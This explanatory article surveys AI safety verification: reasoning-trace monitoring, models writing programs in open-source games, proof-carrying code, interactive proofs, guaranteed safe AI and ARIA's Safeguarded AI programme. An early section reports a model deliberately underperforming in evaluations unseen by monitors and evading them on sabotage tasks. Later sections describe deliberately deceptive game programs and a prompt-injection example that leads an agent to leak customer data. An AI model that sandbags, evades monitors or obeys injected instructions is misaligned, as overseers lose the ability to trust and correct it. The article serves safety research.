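Developers can apply this rule before training, so they could consider the result when choosing an architecture. Sheffield and colleagues make this possible by ignoring the effects of ordinary reinforcement learning, even if it makes the trace illegible in practice. A model can therefore have a low opaque depth and still write traces that nobody understands.

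### Trace monitoring in late 2026

Developers still use traces to watch for misbehaviour, but this has become less reliable for at least one leading model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model's monitorability, or how well somebody can detect its behaviour from its trace, was lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its trace and better at controlling what it writes there. The model card calls the decrease "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

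When OpenAI pushed Astra to avoid detection, the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without its monitors noticing, and it sometimes evaded them on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence of reasoning hidden inside unrelated text. It stresses that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol, and that its own concerns rest largely on these adversarial tests. But the system card, as quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, also reports decreases in OpenAI's standard evaluations.

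This was a known risk. Several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called trace monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. OpenAI still monitors traces inside the company and has extended its monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all external uses of Astra that involve tools. It also acknowledges the need for auditing methods that don't depend on the trace.

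Astra's architecture has raised a separate concern. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped transformers, which run the same layers several times before producing a token. If the number of loops has a fixed limit, the theorem still applies, though the model can do more computation between tokens. If the number could grow with the difficulty of the problem, the model might be able to do long calculations without writing them in the trace. Several safety experts told Fortune that they worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

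According to Sheffield and colleagues, OpenAI's chief scientist has responded that its current frontier models, including Astra, are within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth. If so, Astra can't do vastly more unwritten steps in sequence than a model from 2023. Its extra depth could still explain some of the decrease in monitorability. But training also affects what a model writes in its trace, and limiting depth doesn't control that.

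## Proofs about what a model produces

If a language model writes a short program and only that program acts, people can prove things about the program without proving anything about the model or understanding its weights. Researchers have applied this idea to game strategies, tax calculations and the plans of AI agents. The most ambitious proposal is to build machines that block any potentially dangerous action unless they receive a proof that it is safe.

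### Language models that submit programs

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had language models play games by submitting Python programs that could read each other's code. They first tested how well models understand such programs, using SPARC, their benchmark of 239 strategies for a Prisoner's Dilemma with many rounds. A model reads a strategy's code and predicts whether the strategy will cooperate for ten rounds in a row against an opponent that always cooperates.

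OpenAI's o4-mini did best. It was correct on 87.6% of the strategies, and on 84.2% when the researchers replaced the names in the code with meaningless strings. Weaker models did much better if they reasoned in writing first. Mistral Small, for example, went from 40.2% to 79.7%.

These scores are far from proof, and a player would need to know more than SPARC tests. Running a strategy for ten rounds gives the correct label, which is how Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner obtained theirs. The label is also the same for a program that always cooperates and one that retaliates against defection, although a selfish player would want to exploit the first and cooperate with the second.

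In the games, copies of the model Kimi K2 played each other. A match had ten stages. At each stage both players submitted a program, and the two programs played ten rounds. Each player saw the other's program and the results before writing its next one. One game was the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the other, the Coin Game, two players collect coloured coins on a grid, and if one takes a coin of the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points.

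Some players had instructions to score as many points as possible, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and a third group to deceive whenever it helped. Only the third group regularly wrote programs meant to mislead the opponent, but they didn't score much more than their opponents by doing so. In the Coin Game, the programs became more complicated over time. One simulated the opponent's reply to each possible move and chose the move with the best result.

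In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler. Many ended up as variants of Tit-for-Tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. The programs analysed their opponent's code mostly in the first stage and later relied on the opponent's past moves. Much of the cooperation therefore probably came from repetition, which can support cooperation even between players who can't see each other's code.

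Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also simulated populations in which the more successful types of player spread. In the Coin Game, players that aimed only to score points took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative players was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. The researchers didn't formally verify any of the programs, and they leave open whether code written by language models can meet machine-checked safety proofs.

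Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, explicitly use a language model's reading of the code as a substitute for proof. The model, o4-mini, reads the opponent's program and writes one that should do as well as possible against it. It then revises the program in response to error messages and scores, and the other side takes its turn.

They tried this on three small games in which both players always receive the same payoff. In one, both get 11 if they choose the first action, but both lose 30 if one chooses the first and the other the second. The programs reached the best joint result almost immediately in all three games. The programs did much worse at gathering food on a grid, where the two players had to pick up each item together. The average score varied widely and fell towards the end, and some programs didn't run at all.

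In all these games the players had the same interests, so neither had a reason to write misleading code. Only the model reads the opponent's code, and it does so before the match, so the final program wouldn't detect it if the opponent then submitted different code. FairBot's guarantee is much stronger, because it holds against opponents that try to exploit it.

### Letting a short program decide

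The theorems about FairBot and other modal agents don't depend on who wrote the programs. If two language models each submit DupocBot with a large enough budget, and a referee runs exactly the programs they submitted, both programs cooperate, even if neither model can explain why. A company could also check that its model's program is unexploitable before submitting it, without trusting the model.

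However, the proof covers only the move. Suppose two companies' models negotiate a supply contract, and each submits a program that accepts or rejects the final terms. The proof can show that both programs will accept, but not that the seller's model will later ship sound goods or that the buyer's model will keep the price from competitors.

The proof doesn't guarantee that a model will submit DupocBot. Program equilibrium gives it an incentive to do so, since no other program would earn more points against DupocBot, but a model optimizing for something other than points might submit a different program.

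Many decisions also don't fit into a short program. If the contract requires goods "of satisfactory quality", somebody has to judge whether they are. A program that uses a language model to judge this is short, but its behaviour again depends on billions of weights.

### Code and answers that come with proofs

DupocBot has to search for its own proofs, which takes far more computation than checking them. Proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in the 1990s, makes the sender of a program responsible for finding the proof:

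1. The owner of a computer publishes a rule, for example that programs must never write outside a block of 100 memory cells.
2. The sender supplies a program and a formal proof that it obeys the rule.
3. The owner's computer checks the proof against the program it received.
4. It runs the program only if the proof is valid.

Suppose the program writes to cells 0 to n − 1, but stops before writing anything if n is greater than 100. The proof only has to show that every cell number i satisfies i < n ≤ 100. A language model could write both the program and the proof, since the owner has to trust only the checker. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, mention a 300-line Python checker for the proof language MetaMath.

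In *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026) extend this from programs to individual answers. A named authority, such as a tax office, publishes a rule φ(x, y) that a computer can always evaluate. An answer y complies for the input x if φ(x, y) = 1. For example, the rule might set the tax at 20% of any income above 12,000. If a signed statement shows an income of 30,000, only the answer 3,600 complies.

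The AI system returns its answer with a proof of compliance. Anyone who wants to use the answer has independent software check the proof. Before acting, they record a cryptographic commitment to the question, rule, answer, proof, time and version of the checking software in a ledger that nobody can edit. They reveal the proof only if there is an audit. The ledger prevents them from later denying what they relied on or replacing it with something better.

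Avni and colleagues implemented three examples: calculating tax, checking that a self-driving car follows rules, and making recommendations transparent. For rules about events over time, they use a logic that can express requirements such as "the car stays at least 2 metres from the one in front for the next 10 seconds".

The proof guarantees that the answer follows from the inputs under the published rule. Avni and colleagues explicitly exclude whether the inputs are genuine and whether the rule is right. In the tax example, if the income statement were forged, the proof would still be valid but the tax would be wrong. They also exclude free-form prose, which is most of what people ask chatbots for.

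For simple tax calculations, a proof adds little, because the checking software could redo the arithmetic. Proofs are more useful when checking an answer directly would take a long time. For example, if an AI system claims that no cheaper delivery plan exists, checking a proof may be much quicker than searching through all the alternatives.

An output can also be a plan. Meijer (2026), in *Return of the Theorem*, proposes that AI agents submit their plans to a solver, which checks them against a company's formal rules before the agents act. Suppose a hidden instruction on a web page tricks an agent into planning to email the customer list to a stranger. A rule that customer data may go only to company addresses would block this plan, however the stranger had fooled the model. It wouldn't block a plan to send the list to a colleague's company account that the stranger controls.

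### Conversations that work like proofs

These methods need a rule that a computer can evaluate. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) consider tasks that are hard to formalise, such as checking whether a program's behaviour matches a description in ordinary language. They use interactive proofs, an idea from the 1980s in which a weak but trusted verifier questions a powerful but untrusted prover.

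A standard example concerns two diagrams made of dots and lines. The prover claims that they are really different, so that no rearrangement of the dots turns one diagram into the other. The verifier can test this claim without being able to compare the diagrams itself:

1. It secretly chooses one of the diagrams at random and shuffles the dots.
2. It asks the prover which diagram the shuffled copy came from.
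3. It repeats this 20 times and accepts the claim only if the prover is always right.

If the diagrams are different, a powerful prover can always answer correctly. If they are the same apart from the arrangement of the dots, the shuffled copy is equally likely to have come from either one, so the prover can only guess. Its chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million.

An interactive proof must be complete, meaning that an honest prover can convince the verifier of true claims with high probability. It must also be sound, meaning that no prover can get a false claim accepted except with low probability. Hammond and Adam-Day want neural networks to learn interactive proofs, so they define a training game in which the verifier commits to a strategy, the prover responds, and both are scored on the worst case over all inputs. They prove that the approximate equilibria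 of this game are exactly the valid interactive proofs. In an earlier version of the game, where the prover sends a single message and the verifier decides, an equilibrium may not be a valid proof.

In practice, Hammond and Adam-Day trained the networks on example problems, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that these verifiers are sound. In their first test, the verifier had to recognise matching pairs of small diagrams, and they limited it so that it couldn't do this alone. With their protocol, it learned to do so almost perfectly. Three other protocols, including a debate between two provers, brought no improvement.

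Hammond and Adam-Day then tested the protocols on programming problems. For each problem, they took two correct solutions and had a language model add a subtle bug to one, typically by changing about seven characters. GPT-4o acted as the prover and the smaller GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. The best protocols improved accuracy by around 11% compared with a verifier trained alone, but this gap depended partly on the training method. When they replaced some of the verifier's guesses with the right answers during training, the verifier trained alone became much more accurate, while the effect on the protocols was small and mixed.

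Hammond and Adam-Day warn against treating the method in its current form as a guarantee of safety. They add that the training is itself risky because it partly rewards a powerful model for misleading a weaker one.

### Machines that refuse to act without a proof

Tegmark and Omohundro want to go much further and build proof checking into physical devices. They propose "provable contracts", which are rules that secure hardware enforces before a device acts. Their main example is a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, orders the DNA from a laboratory and spreads the virus with drones. They would require a proof at every step. Chips would run only certified programs, DNA synthesis machines would fill only orders that came with a proof of safety, and drones would need such a proof to take off.

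They don't expect the most powerful certified systems to be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. Instead, neural networks would discover useful algorithms, and AI would turn these into ordinary code with proofs. The AI could write the code directly or extract an algorithm from a trained network's weights. Researchers have so far managed such extraction only for small networks and simple tasks.

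Writing verified code directly has made faster progress. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark reports that AI systems could produce code that met a formal specification in 82% of cases in the language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. In one year, the success rate for proving existing code correct rose from 68% to 96%. These rates don't measure whether the specifications were the right ones.

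Tegmark and Omohundro argue that proof is the only path to controllable superintelligence. Their argument starts from Gödel's completeness theorem, which implies that a statement has a proof if it is true in every situation the axioms allow. So if a safety property has no proof, some such situation violates it, and a sufficiently powerful adversary might find that situation.

This is convincing for a computer that the axioms describe completely, although the proof could still be too long for anyone to write down. It is much less convincing for a laboratory or a city, because any usable description of these will leave things out, so the axioms may allow situations that can never occur. A proof might then be missing because the description is incomplete, even when there is no real danger.

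### One action at a time

In 2024 David Dalrymple and other researchers described a general scheme called guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts: a world model, which describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings; a specification of acceptable outcomes; and a verifier, which checks a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

Suppose an AI system drives a car towards a stationary obstacle and proposes an action every half second. The three parts might look like this:

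- **World model:** the brakes can reduce the car's speed by at least 4 metres per second every second, and the distance sensor is wrong by at most 1 metre.
- **Specification:** the car never touches the obstacle.
- **Verifier:** it accepts an action only with a proof that the car will still be able to stop in time afterwards.

A car travelling at v metres per second then needs at most v²/8 metres to stop. The certificate for an action is a proof that the car will have at least this much distance left after it. If no certificate arrives, a simple backup controller applies the brakes. Ignoring the time the checks take, the last moments might go as follows:

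1. The car travels at 12 metres per second and the sensor reads 30 metres, so the true distance is at least 29.
2. The AI system proposes to keep the same speed for half a second. This uses up 6 metres and leaves at least 23. Stopping takes at most 18, so the verifier accepts.
3. The sensor now reads 24 metres, and the AI system proposes the same action again. This could leave only 17 metres, so no valid certificate exists.
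4. The backup controller brakes, and the car stops at least 5 metres before the obstacle.

Each accepted action leaves the backup controller able to stop the car. By induction, the car never hits the obstacle, whatever the AI system proposes, so the proof does not require analysing the network that makes the proposals.

*Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's May 2026 plan for a British research programme, describes systems of this kind, with a main controller, a monitor and a backup. It also covers probabilistic specifications, which might, for example, limit the probability of harm relative to doing nothing.

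### When the world differs from the model

Suppose the road is icy and the brakes achieve only half the assumed deceleration. Stopping from 12 metres per second takes 36 metres instead of 18, and the car hits the obstacle at about 7 metres per second. The certificates are still valid, because they are theorems about a car that brakes at the assumed rate.

In 2024, Andrew Dickson and other critics raised the general objection that a proof concerns a mathematical description, and nobody can prove that the description matches the world. For a car, engineers at least know roughly what to measure. The DNA machine is a much harder case, because a proof that a sequence is "safe for humans" would need a reliable model of how any virus it encodes would behave in people. The machine could instead compare each order with a list of known dangerous sequences, but this wouldn't stop a new virus.

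The objection is particularly strong against Tegmark's more ambitious claims. In another talk, also called *Provably Safe AI*, he described the aim as making harm "impossible according to the laws of physics". But a proof about a real device depends on facts about that device as well as the laws of physics, and somebody may have tampered with it. Tegmark and Omohundro list reliable sensors and the detection of tampering as unsolved problems. They mention an attack in which someone adds a hidden capacitor to a chip during manufacturing. The capacitor slowly charges and eventually opens a back door.

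Omohundro replies that he mainly wants to use proofs for more mundane purposes than judging DNA, and that engineers can design systems to be easy to verify. The post *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]* argues that proofs are workable for self-driving cars, but its author added "Modulo Assumptions" to the title after a critic pointed out that the argument depends on more than proof.

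Ammann proposes continually checking whether new observations fit the world model. In the example, this check would detect the weak brakes only once the car was braking, which is too late. The designers could assume weak brakes from the start, but the car would then have to start braking at twice the distance, even on dry roads. More realistic assumptions about danger often make a system slower or less useful.

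These replies make the approach much more credible for systems whose surroundings people understand well. But they also mean giving up the claim that proof can guarantee safety against a superintelligent adversary, since such an adversary would look for any false assumption. Ammann accepts that as AI takes over proving, people will have to place their trust mainly in the specifications and assumptions, and examine them carefully.

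The gap between model and world is probably smallest for software, because processors are built to follow a precise description. Even there, the specification can miss something important. Tegmark and Omohundro say it is easy to specify that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials. A system that meets this specification could still let in somebody who has stolen a password, because the stolen password is valid.

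### Safeguarded AI by late 2026

The largest public test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that started in 2024 under Dalrymple. It originally aimed to show that powerful AI could do valuable work behind a "gatekeeper" that lets through only actions with a proof of safety, and to persuade the world to deploy such AI only in this way.

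In April 2025 the programme had nine teams working on applications. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes two of them. One planned to verify AI systems that manage business processes. The other wanted AI agents to coordinate millions of electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries on the power grid, where a lack of safety guarantees had kept companies from using such methods.

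The programme then changed direction twice. In November 2025 it cancelled an £18 million project to develop specialised AI for writing models and proofs. Dalrymple wrote in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models were improving faster than he had expected and would soon have many of the necessary abilities. The money went to software tools that help AI agents write and check formal proofs.

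ARIA later dropped the planned second phase of applications to physical systems but let existing projects finish. ARIA explains on its *Safeguarded AI* page that the programme had assumed companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, and that this assumption turned out to be false. Ammann, who replaced Dalrymple as director, also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before.

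The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. An earlier American project, HACMS, showed that formally verified software could withstand sustained attacks by expert testers, even on a helicopter with people on board. But writing the proofs took an enormous amount of human work, and ARIA hopes AI can now do most of it. Dalrymple suggested a formally verified firewall for the connections that power grids and water systems use as a first demonstration.

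The funded teams will build important software components with machine-checked proofs, and a separate team will attack the results. ARIA acknowledges in its call for proposals that attackers will still have other ways in, but argues that defenders could then focus their limited resources on those. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* notice, each team will receive £2.5–3.5 million, and the next deadline for proposals is 31 October 2026. ARIA has not yet announced the winners of the first round, which closed in July.
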